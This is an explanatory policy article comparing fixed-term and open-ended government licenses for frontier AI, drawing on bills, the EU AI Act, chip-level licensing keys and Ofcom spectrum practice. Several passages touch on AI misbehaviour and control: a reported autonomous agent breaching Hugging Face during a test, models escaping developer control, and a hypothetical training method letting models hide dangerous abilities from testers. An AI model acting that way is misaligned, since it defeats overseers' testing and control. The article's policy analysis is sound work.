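# Fixed-Term and Open-Ended Licenses for Frontier AI

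## What a frontier AI license would be, and how it could end

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the companies that build them. A license is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Several proposals since 2023 would require a company to get a license to train a very large model, to release one, or to be in the business at all. The idea comes from older industries. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where firms get permission first, report regularly to the government and follow safety rules. The paper argued that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI, where other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate.

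Licensing proposals describe in some detail who should need a license and what an applicant should have to show, but few settle how long the license lasts. This matters because models, and what people know about them, change after a regulator grants a license. Anderljung and colleagues noted that the assessed risk of a released model can change as testers learn more about it or engineers find ways to make it more capable. The duration of the license largely determines who must then reopen the original decision.

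### How licenses end

The holder of a license can give it up (surrender), as a developer might after retiring a model. The regulator can end it (revocation), normally on grounds listed in a statute and after some form of hearing. A license can also end on a set date (expiry). A holder who wants to continue past that date applies for renewal, and the regulator then decides whether to grant another term (renewal review). If it refuses, the license expires. Regulators can often suspend a license as well, which stops the activity temporarily without ending the license.

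A fixed-term license ends on a stated date unless the regulator renews it. An open-ended license lasts until the holder surrenders it or the regulator revokes it.

The difference between fixed-term and open-ended licenses is easiest to see when neither the regulator nor the developer acts. Suppose a regulator licenses a model in January 2027, then takes no action for two years because it is short of staff, and the developer files nothing. A two-year license would require the developer to switch the model off in January 2029, while an open-ended license would let it stay in service.

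Suppose that tests in 2028 produce worrying but inconclusive results. The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed point, and the side that bears it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. At a renewal review, the developer would usually bear the burden and so lose the license. The same results would usually let the developer keep its license in a revocation case, because the regulator would bear the burden there.

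Existing licensing systems modify both designs. Many fixed-term systems have a rule of administrative continuation, which keeps an expired license in force while a timely renewal application is pending, so a regulator's delay does not force the holder to stop operating. Some develop a renewal expectancy, a presumption in law or in practice that the regulator will renew an existing holder's license. Open-ended systems can add a periodic safety review, which is compulsory and takes place at set intervals. Renewal or periodic review may center on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A fixed-term license with a strong renewal expectancy can work much like an open-ended license with a demanding periodic review, even though their statutes look very different.

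### What the license attaches to

Anderljung and colleagues noted in a footnote that a government could license either an activity or the entity that carries it out. A license for a developer would cover whatever the company builds while the license lasts, and losing it would stop the whole business. A license for a model would cover only that model, so the choice matters when companies replace their models within months. A government could also license the data center where training takes place. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes separate licenses for computing facilities, training runs and applications of trained models.

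The effect of an expiry date depends on what is licensed. Permission for a training run largely ends when the run does, which leaves the question of how long the finished model should be licensed. A data center stays in one place for years and inspectors can visit it, so a fixed-term license for one would work much like a fixed-term license for a power station.

Ending a license is hardest when it covers a model, because anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, can run it. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta announced the language model LLaMa in February 2023 and shared it with researchers who applied for access, and that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. If Meta had held a license with an end date, its expiry could have restricted Meta but could not have removed those copies. An end date therefore has the most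 effect on models that a developer keeps on its own servers and sells access to.

### Duration in the licensing proposals

The wording of the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues would fit either a fixed-term or an open-ended license. A license to deploy a model would be "granted and sustained if the deployer demonstrated compliance" with a set of safety standards. "Sustained" implies that permission depends on continued compliance, and "demonstrated" implies that the company must prove it. The licensing section gives no term or renewal procedure. The paper does mention revocation as a power that a supervisory authority could borrow from financial regulation, where European supervisors can withdraw a bank's authorization. Its recommended safety standards also call for new risk assessments after events such as the discovery of a new capability, without setting a regular schedule. Together,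 these provisions lean toward an open-ended license with reviews as needed, although the paper doesn't choose between the two designs.

The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023 would similarly make a license conditional on the developer maintaining programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. *Model Legislation* (2024), from the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, combined permits for advanced AI with separate emergency powers so that the government could act quickly without relying on the permit.

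The most procedural of the early schemes is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. It applies to any model whose planned training exceeds a large threshold of computation, and it runs in stages:

1. Before training, the regulator grants a Training Authorization. This fixes the details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and the security measures that the regulator has verified.
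2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator writes a list of requirements for legal deployment and the company plans experiments to meet each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of legal use, plus instructions for continued safety.

The choice of template affects how long a license lasts. Under American aviation rules, a type certificate stays in force until the holder surrenders it, the FAA suspends or revokes it, or the FAA sets an end date. An AI licensing scheme that copied this feature along with the rest of the aviation template would be open-ended by default. It would rely on the instructions for continued safety where other schemes rely on a renewal review.

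Legislators have been no more specific. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate, which would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. A company wishing to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would evaluate it with a test designed by the Office and submit the results, rather than apply for a license in the strict sense. The head of the Office could open a review, would have 90 days to complete it, and could prohibit deployment if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that had not been sufficiently mitigated. The company could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

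Under the bill, the power to prohibit a model depends on a review, which begins when someone seeks to deploy the model. No clause sets an end date for a clearance, provides for renewal, or gives the Office an express power to withdraw a model already on the market. Regulations might have filled these gaps, but on the text alone, a model not prohibited during its 90-day review would have had indefinite permission, with weaker means of ending it than an ordinary open-ended license has. Owners of large data centers would only have had to report the location and ownership of their facilities. The bill set the threshold for "large" at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A facility with that capacity, running at full capacity, would reach the bill's training threshold in under twelve days.

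One American proposal would license AI companies themselves for a fixed term. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the National AI Charter framework, which Representative Jayapal released on October 1, 2026. Congress would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter the smaller ones. All charters would come up for reapproval every ten years. The plan would also license products, since high-risk systems would need their own federal approval before release.

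The framework is modeled on national banks, but its charters come up for reapproval after ten years, whereas Congress made national bank charters perpetual in 1927. Ten years is a long time in this field. A charter granted in 2016 would have come up for its first reapproval in 2026. The transformer, the design behind current language models, dates from 2017, and *Certified Safe* estimates that the computation used for training has grown more than fourfold a year since then. A ten-year term could still be useful for questions that change slowly, such as who owns a company and how it governs itself. But a review every ten years would come far too late to judge the safety of the company's models, which is presumably why the framework pairs it with approval of individual systems and with safety certifications that executives sign every quarter.

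### The FRONTIER Act: licenses for the assessors

The most developed bill of 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require licenses for private assessors of AI developers' safety practices, but not for the developers themselves. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one of these assessors, called independent verification organizations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licenses.

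Do those licenses expire? The bill sets no term and no renewal procedure. It does tell the Under Secretary to write licensing regulations within 180 days of enactment, including any further rules "reasonably necessary" to run the system, and a term could conceivably enter that way. As drafted, the assessor's license is open-ended, with six findings that oblige the Under Secretary to revoke it:

- the assessor's plan, which it files when it applies, is materially misleading or inaccurate;
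- the assessor departs from that plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models that it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
- changes in technology have made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to comply with its duties under the Act.

The finding on obsolescence is unusual in a revocation clause. Legislatures often use an expiry date to keep methods up to date, since every holder must then show that its methods still work. Here an official at the Commerce Department must instead notice that a holder's methods are obsolete and make a finding.

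Under the clause on failed models, the assessor loses its license unless it shows that it spotted the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not carrying it out. So an open-ended license can still leave part of the burden of proof with the holder. The holder would have good reason to contest the loss of its license, since the bill shields an assessor from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, but only if it held a license when it made the assessment.

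Developers face a registration requirement that resembles a one-year license. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew annually. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details. The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to reject a truthful statement, and nobody re-examines a model's safety at renewal. Operating without a current statement costs $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which a company of that size could pay without much trouble. Annual renewal by itself guarantees very little, because its effect depends on what the holder has to prove each time.

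A different part of the bill provides for re-examining safety. The assessor must report on each very large developer at least every six months, and must file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. These reviews are not tied to a license, and a bad report does not stop a model. However, an assessor who sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

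The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time only by making a new finding based on current facts. If the developer asks for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, describes the section as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

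That section has all the features of a fixed-term license, but they apply to the government. Permission to run the model is the default and needs no renewal, while a prohibition expires unless officials justify it again. A supporter of expiring licenses would want the permission to expire instead. The drafters did address a problem that any expiring license for a model would also face. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers versions of the model made by further training, compression or merging, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without such a rule, a company could escape an order or an expiry date by making small changes to the model and renaming it.

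### A European certificate that does expire

The European Union has already enacted a time limit on permission for a related category of AI. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers of some "high-risk" systems to obtain a certificate from a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state. Under Article 44, a certificate is valid for at most five years if the AI is part of a product covered by other EU safety law, such as a medical device, and for at most four years if it falls under the Act's own list of sensitive uses. The provider can request an extension of up to the same maximum length, but the notified body must reassess the system before granting it. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate before it expires if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem.

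So European legislators combined expiry with withdrawal. But the certificates apply to particular high-risk systems. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter of the Act, which imposes duties on their providers without requiring a certificate, so Article 44 is only a precedent for frontier licensing.

| Instrument | What needs permission | Term | Renewal | Revocation or other sanction |
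|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide deployment of a frontier model, possibly its development | Silent | Silent, though the holder must show compliance to "sustain" the license | Regulator may revoke |
| Senate bill of 2024 | Nothing in advance; the Office may prohibit a deployment after review | Silent | Silent | Silent once the review is over |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Operating as an AI company | Ten years | Reapproval | Separation orders for companies that abuse market dominance |
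| FRONTIER Act, assessors | Acting as an independent verification organization | Silent | Silent | Compulsory on six findings |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Nothing beyond a current disclosure statement | One year | New statement and fee | Silent on cancellation; $10,000 a day for operating without a statement |
| EU AI Act, Article 44 | Placing certain high-risk systems on the market | Up to four or five years | Reassessment at the provider's request | Suspension or withdrawal |

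### The position in December 2026

No federal statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model in the United States. The 2024 Senate bill died when that Congress ended, two weeks after the bill was introduced. Jayapal's plan is a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill. The FRONTIER Act is pending but may change. Representative Lori Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19, and no bill text had followed a week later, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. Her revision concerns state law, which the original bill would largely displace and the new one would leave in force where it protects people better.

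Like the FRONTIER Act, most current proposals let a developer proceed until the government stops it, but they differ on how hard it should be for the government to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted both a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

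Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated one of the more cautious draft bills. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 people being killed or badly hurt, or of losses above $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft works like an open-ended license that a court can interrupt, with the burden of proof always on the government.

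A power that can be used only after a specified kind of incident may fail to cover the incidents that matter, as Lieu's bill illustrates. He and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Read literally, the bill's definitions would probably exclude the event that prompted it. A fixed-term license expires whether or not anyone foresaw the right kind of incident, though it may expire long after the damage.

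Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, starting in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of AI legislation was still unclear. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in frontier model safety, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

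## The case for licenses that expire

Hardly anyone has argued at length that AI licenses should expire. The case for it draws on a legal paper about AI licensing, several designs for computer chips that need repeated authorization, and an older debate about laws that lapse unless the legislature renews them.

### A limit on what the holder is entitled to

The most direct argument comes from Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts would treat a requirement that developers get approval to train or release a model. They argue that a license with no end date creates an indefinite entitlement, a legally protected claim that the government cannot take away without fair procedure. If licenses lapsed unless renewed on time, the government would not have to go through that procedure. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define what a developer may expect before,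 during and after the life of a license. They rely on *Board of Regents v. Roth*, a 1972 Supreme Court case about a professor whose university chose not to renew his one-year contract.

Suppose two developers get licenses on the same day in 2027, one for two years and the other open-ended. In 2034, the developer with the open-ended license still has the claim it was granted in 2027, based on that year's evidence. The developer with the two-year license has had to apply for renewal three times, each time with no claim beyond the term it had been given.

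Developers also spend heavily long before they have a product. Mark and Scher warn that money spent on development before training could by itself create an expectation of entitlement. They add that the government might have to compensate a developer under the Constitution's Takings Clause if it restricts a model's release, but they leave that question open. With a stated end date, investors would at least know from the start how long the permission they were paying for would last.

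But this would relieve the government of a duty to treat the holder fairly, and developers would answer that they need that protection before they spend billions on a data center. The government may also need the relief less than it seems. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to let a regulator end a license before a full hearing when a model poses imminent danger, as they have let officials seize diseased food. A limited entitlement would therefore help mainly when the evidence is troubling but there is no emergency. That could still be most of the time, since developers and regulators will often disagree about what a test result means.

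### Permission that ends when nobody acts

If a license has an end date and the regulator is slow to decide on renewal, the developer loses its legal permission to continue when that date passes. But expiry alone doesn't stop the developer, because someone still has to notice that it has carried on and take it to court. Several researchers have therefore designed chips that would stop working when their authorization ran out.

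Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. It works like this:

1. The regulator issues a license, a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
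2. When the chip starts up, it searches its memory for an unused license. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the license names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, which prevents an owner from using one license twice.
3. If the chip finds a valid license, it records the serial number as used and adds the cycles to its allowance. Otherwise it refuses to compute.
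4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's sample license covers 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for AI chips, would use that up in just under seven days. The regulator could then stop the chip "simply by not re-issuing new licenses."

A regulator can stop a chip more reliably by letting its license expire than by sending it a command to shut down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown locations. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call non-renewal the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a command to stop. If the chip needs renewed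 permission to continue, blocking messages will not keep it running.

These keys authorize a chip, whereas most licensing proposals cover a model or a developer, but a regulator could connect the two. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would need a license only for particular actions, such as a very large training run. An authority would grant that license to developers that had passed an audit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which authorities could approve or deny each renewal based on current risk levels and the holder's compliance with safety rules.

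A license key can expire on a date or after a set amount of computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists elapsed time among the things a chip could measure, along with energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use.

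Whether a license expires on a date or after a set amount of computation affects how quickly a refusal takes effect. If every key expires on March 31, every chip stops that day, however little its owner has used it. But the chip would need a protected clock to track the date, because its owner controls its power supply and network connection. A key for a set amount of computation needs only a secure counter, but it has no fixed end date. If a chip holds four of Petrie's sample licenses when the regulator stops issuing them, it can run continuously for about four more weeks. Its owner could also put it in storage and use those four weeks of computation years later.

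Petrie would deter hoarding by making owners prove that they had used their old licenses before they got more. He would also like chips to store several licenses, so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt legitimate work, but a chip with spare licenses could keep running after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Smaller allowances would run out sooner, but owners would have to renew them more often. O'Gara and colleagues list the right size for these allowances as an open research question.

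A limit on computation seems better suited to a license for a training run, because the developer plans the amount of computation in advance. A deployed model has no natural total, so an expiry date would make more sense for its license.

The technology is still some way from supporting a licensing system. In 2024, Petrie thought that a firmware version might be ready within a year and more secure hardware within two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats development time as a central unresolved constraint, since new chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones. O'Gara and colleagues cite a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor they already own.

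**When a lapse is a mistake.** A renewal can fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the developer filing the wrong form or the regulator falling behind. Hospitals and banks that had built services on the model would then lose them. An ordinary legal lapse usually leaves time to fix the error, because the regulator can hold off enforcement or a judge can step in, but a chip would stop at once. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown "too drastic," partly because it would disrupt other work on the same system. Even if renewal failed for only one chip in 10,000, a cluster of 100,000 would lose ten chips every time the keys came due.

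Some proposals soften what happens when a license expires. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that an expired license could slow a chip down instead of shutting it off, and that chips could check their licenses offline, so that a lost connection would not count as a lapse. Petrie and colleagues propose "baseline rulesets," which would guarantee a minimum of computing even after a license lapsed. This minimum might cover small clusters, or particular models that an authority had signed as safe. The authority could not revoke that signature, though, and Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not learn a model's full danger until long after its release.

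Administrative continuation, the usual legal safeguard, would protect users by keeping a license in force while the regulator considered a renewal application. It would also greatly weaken this argument, because a slow regulator would then extend the license by doing nothing. Only holders who failed to apply on time would lose their permission by default.

### A later decision with better information

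A regulator should know more about a model after two years of use than on the day it granted the license. The fullest account of why this favors an end date is Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), which studies American laws that expire on a set date unless the legislature renews them. The practice goes back at least to the Constitution, which bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Gersen cites Alexander Hamilton's argument that this rule would force Congress to debate "once at least in every two years" whether to keep an army.

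Gersen argues that a later decision can use information at least as good as what informed the first, because it can draw on everything people knew then plus whatever they have learned since. Deciding again is valuable when the first decision was likely to be wrong, but it takes effort and rarely changes anything when the first was probably right.

The value of renewal reviews depends on how often the regulator underestimates a model's danger when it grants the license. Suppose that one licensed model in 20 is more dangerous than the regulator believed, and that a renewal review catches half of those. The regulator would then find one such model in every 40 reviews, on average. If it had misjudged only one model in 200, it would need 400 reviews to find one. Supporters of expiry would say that the true rate for frontier AI is closer to one in 20, and that missing even one such model could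 be catastrophic. These rates are invented, and reliable ones would be hard to get before a licensing system had run for some time.

Repeated review might also make developers more candid. Gersen argues that private parties who know more than legislators have less reason to mislead them if they must come back later and can be punished for having done so. Developers know more about their models than a regulator does. But Gersen expects the benefit to be greatest where the two sides would otherwise meet only once, and a frontier developer would presumably deal with its regulator all year, so the benefit may be smaller here.

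Expiry could help developers too. Gersen notes that people tend to overestimate new and vivid risks, and a temporary measure gives the alarm time to fade before anyone makes a long-term commitment. If a regulator imposed harsh conditions on a license just after a serious incident, the developer could ask for lighter ones at renewal.

Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws inherently take more work. A temporary law takes more work in the year it comes up for renewal and less in the years just before, because opponents have little reason to fight to repeal a law that is about to expire. Similarly, if a license had six months left, regulators might let a worrying case wait for renewal instead of starting revocation proceedings. That would save effort but leave the model running in the meantime.

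Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, rejects most of the case for temporary laws. She argues that legislators can amend a law with no end date whenever they learn something new. Her example is the American ban on entry by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and lifted in 2008 as scientific opinion changed. A supporter of expiry might reply that Congress took 15 years to make the correction.

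Her more serious objection is that legislators often ignore new information when a law comes up for renewal. Interest groups gather at each expiry date to protect what they have, and legislators benefit from the attention. Gersen concedes part of this. Congress extended a tax credit meant to encourage hiring, and made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, so renewal was not automatic.

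An end date also changes what people do before it arrives. Gersen observes that they rush to collect a temporary benefit and put off expensive changes that are worthwhile only if the rules last. A developer with 18 months left on its license might sign up as many customers as possible and postpone an expensive safety upgrade. The extra customers would make it harder for the regulator to refuse renewal.

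*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal in Congress and finds that whether a temporary law is renewed depends on the law that would apply after a lapse, and on whether key legislators could accept it, rather than on the temporary policy itself. The equivalent for AI is what happens to users when a license ends. If a lapse would switch off a model that millions of people rely on, the regulator will find it hard to refuse renewal, whatever the test results. Refusal is much more realistic if those users can move to a newer model that already has a license.

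Research on American state laws gives some support to this. Jones and Quandt report in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that expiry dates work best when people believe the threat of expiry and when renewal is an active choice. They found that without credibility and intensive review, the dates become "symbolic deadlines." They studied the economic effects of expiry for state agencies and rules, so their results provide little direct evidence about safety.

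Kysar accepts that her objections are weaker for emergency and experimental measures. Licensing frontier AI would be an experiment by almost any standard, so the argument from better information is probably stronger here than for tax breaks.

### Refusal without an accusation

To revoke a license, a regulator normally has to single out a company and show that something has gone wrong. Officials may put that off as long as they can, especially if the company is large and has good lawyers. If every license ends on a date known in advance, the question of whether a company should keep its license comes up automatically. The regulator can refuse renewal because the developer has not provided enough evidence, without claiming that it broke a rule.

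Writers on AI licensing have not spelled this argument out, but Mark and Scher supply part of it. They think a court may require a hearing on an AI company's level of fault before the government terminates its license, whereas the professor in *Roth* was owed neither a hearing nor reasons when his contract ran out. Similarly, venture capital investors often provide money in stages, as Gersen notes, which lets them abandon a project at set points. An investor who declines to fund the next stage doesn't have to prove that the founder did anything wrong.

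Expiry would be most useful when nobody is at fault. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that a common training method produces models that can hide dangerous abilities from testers. Developers who used the method in good faith have broken no rule. At renewal, the regulator could ask each of them to show that its model is free of the problem. A revocation clause could cover the same situation, much as the FRONTIER Act lists obsolete methods among its grounds for revoking an assessor's license. But an official would still have to open a case against each license holder.

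Refusing to renew a license would often look like an accusation anyway. If a regulator renewed nine developers' licenses and turned down the tenth, customers and investors would suspect that the tenth had done something wrong. The regulator might also have to defend the different treatment in court. Mark and Scher advise regulators to document noncompliance when they deny licenses to some developers more often than others, in case a company claims that they treated it irrationally.

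Officials could also abuse the freedom to refuse renewal without proving fault. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that state legislatures use to influence the agendas of boards and agencies. An official with a renewal decision pending could likewise press a developer for concessions unrelated to safety, such as better terms on a government contract. Petrie and colleagues recognize this risk in their chip designs. They point out that whoever sets a general rule cannot easily use it against one company, because it applies to everyone, while the power to issue licenses can be used against a particular target.

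With chips, that leverage would cross borders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states would find it unacceptable for one authority to be able to disable their hardware remotely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a license from any one of several governments could be enough, so that no single government could shut down a chip by withholding its signature. They also consider requiring signatures from all or most of the governments, which would guard against reckless approvals but make renewal easier to block.

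Within one country, the obvious protection against vindictive refusals is to make the regulator publish its criteria and give written reasons for every refusal. Companies could then challenge such refusals more easily. But the regulator would again have to explain in public what was wrong with a particular company, which a fixed expiry date was meant to avoid.

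## The case for open-ended licenses, with and without compulsory review

The regulator could review an open-ended license only when something seems wrong, or the law could also require a review every few years. The AI proposals that lean toward open-ended licenses contain little defense of leaving out an end date, so the case for doing so has to draw on other fields. Much of it comes from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which has issued both kinds of license for radio frequencies and published its reasons.

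### Asking again before the money is back

The main worry about licenses that expire is what economists call the hold-up problem. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) gives the example of a supplier who could adopt a technology that lowers his costs. Once he has paid for it and can't get the money back, his customers can insist on lower prices and take the gain for themselves. If he expects this, he may not adopt the technology, even though it is worth more than it costs.

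A regulator deciding on a renewal can be in the same position as those customers. Suppose a developer with a two-year license spends $100 million on a service that would bring in $30 million a year for five years after running costs, or $150 million in all. When it applies for renewal, it has earned $60 million and stands to lose the other $90 million. The regulator could demand concessions costing nearly that much, and the developer would still do better to agree than to close the service. A developer that expected to give up $60 million would earn $90 million on an outlay of $100 million, so it would not invest. The regulator would have much less to bargain with if the license had no end date and could be revoked only for serious cause.

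Some of those concessions might be worth having, however. An expensive new safety measure and a political favor both cost the developer money, but the public would want the regulator to be able to demand the safety measure. Supporters of expiry see that power as a main reason for having renewals.

An official can also put pressure on a company by delaying a decision. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026), a study of whether checks among politicians help new firms enter a market, describes how officials with discretion over permits can hold up businesses by creating artificial delays. It also notes that fixed regulatory costs are hardest on small firms because they are short of capital. Repeated renewals would probably be harder on small AI developers than on large ones for the same reason. Administrative continuation, which keeps a license in force while its renewal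 is pending, would remove much of the official's leverage, although investors might still hesitate to fund a company awaiting renewal.

### Ofcom's licenses without an end date

Ofcom usually auctions the right to use mobile frequencies. Its standard license, as it explained in *Enabling mmWave spectrum for new uses* (2023) and in a later reply to a member of the public, works as follows:

- The license continues until the holder surrenders it or Ofcom revokes it.
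- For the first 20 years, Ofcom cannot revoke it for reasons of spectrum management, such as a better use for the frequencies, and cannot charge more than the auction price.
- After that, Ofcom can revoke it for those reasons with at least five years' notice, and can charge an annual fee.

Ofcom can also revoke licenses on some other grounds. Its license terms for Vodafone and Telefónica, for example, let it revoke for a breach or to comply with a direction from a government minister.

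The annual fee achieves some of what a renewal review would. Ofcom (2024) sets it at the estimated market value of the frequencies, so that a company making poor use of them has a reason to give them back. The network company Arqiva returned most of one national license when it learned that such fees were coming. But market value is hard to estimate. Ofcom later announced cuts to some fees as evidence mounted that they were out of line with the market, according to *Ofcom cuts the cost of spectrum for mobile phones* by Frontier Economics, a consultancy that advised Vodafone during the review.

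Ofcom has also removed end dates from existing licenses to encourage investment. In 2013 it did so for two wireless broadband operators, saying that this should remove "the main obstacle to investment" and would be a more proportionate and cost-effective process, according to ISPreview's *UK Wireless Broadband Operators Gain Indefinite 28GHz Licenses* (2013). It gave its reasons more fully a year later in *Variation of UK Broadband's 3.4 GHz Licence* (2014). UK Broadband, whose license would expire in July 2018, planned a network reaching about 45% of the population. It wanted to spend heavily before 2018 but said it could not justify the cost without long-term certainty. Ofcom could have let the license expire and auctioned the frequencies. It decided that a better user might not appear and would take time to get started, whereas UK Broadband already offered a service in London. Ofcom had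 to rely partly on the company's own account of its plans, and the company stood to gain from the decision.

The evidence that longer licenses increase investment is mixed. Ofcom's *Mobile spectrum licence duration and mobile network operators' investment decisions* (2023) reports that the only earlier study Ofcom knew of, from 2019, had found a strong positive link. Consultants hired by Ofcom repeated the analysis with newer data and found no statistically significant link. They also compared spending in years 11 to 15, when companies with 15-year licenses might be expected to cut back as their licenses neared expiry. Companies with longer licenses tended to invest less in those years, though this result was not robust. The data were noisy, recorded investment by company rather than by license, and covered little more than one generation of mobile technology. Comparing 15-year licenses with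 longer ones also reveals little about a two-year license, where hold-up should be a much bigger problem.

Ofcom has since used fixed terms itself. In its 2023 consultation on very high frequencies for 5G in cities, it proposed 15-year licenses because nobody could tell who would use the frequencies best in the future. It thought less than ten years might discourage investment and 20 years could leave the frequencies with the wrong companies for too long. BT/EE, Vodafone and the equipment maker Ericsson all preferred indefinite licenses. Ofcom still confirmed the 15-year term that September, and in October 2025 EE, O2 and VodafoneThree each won licenses for £13 million, as MLex (2025) reported. So the end date did not keep the big operators away, although they might have paid more for licenses without one.

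An indefinite license protects investors only as far as the limits on revocation do. In *Final decision to revoke the 40 GHz 'Spectrum Access' licence* (2023), Ofcom revoked a license that UK Broadband had won in 2008 and whose 15-year initial term had ended. UK Broadband's owner, the mobile operator Three, argued that operators would now hesitate to build networks that might not pay for themselves within the initial term. Ofcom replied that no holder had been entitled to expect to keep the license, and that it would judge future cases individually. Three's argument suggests that investors relied mostly on the guaranteed initial term and the notice period, so a fixed-term license as long as that initial term could offer nearly as much security.

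### From radio networks to AI models

*Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2022) argues that long licenses encourage the holder to invest but keep resources from newcomers who could use them better, while short ones do the opposite. Spectrum regulators face this trade-off because companies generally can't use the same frequencies in the same place without interfering with each other. AI models don't interfere with each other this way, so refusing one developer's renewal would free nothing for a rival. One of the main reasons for ending spectrum licenses on a fixed date therefore mostly doesn't apply to AI, which makes open-ended licenses look better for AI than for radio.

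Safety, however, is a reason for shorter notice, because a model can turn out to be far more dangerous than anyone realized when the regulator licensed it. Ofcom's five-year notice period would be too long in that case, since most models would be retired before it ended. A law that borrowed from Ofcom would have to distinguish between reasons for revocation. It could protect investors by requiring long notice when the government changes its policy on, say, who may own an AI company, but allow immediate suspension when there is evidence of danger.

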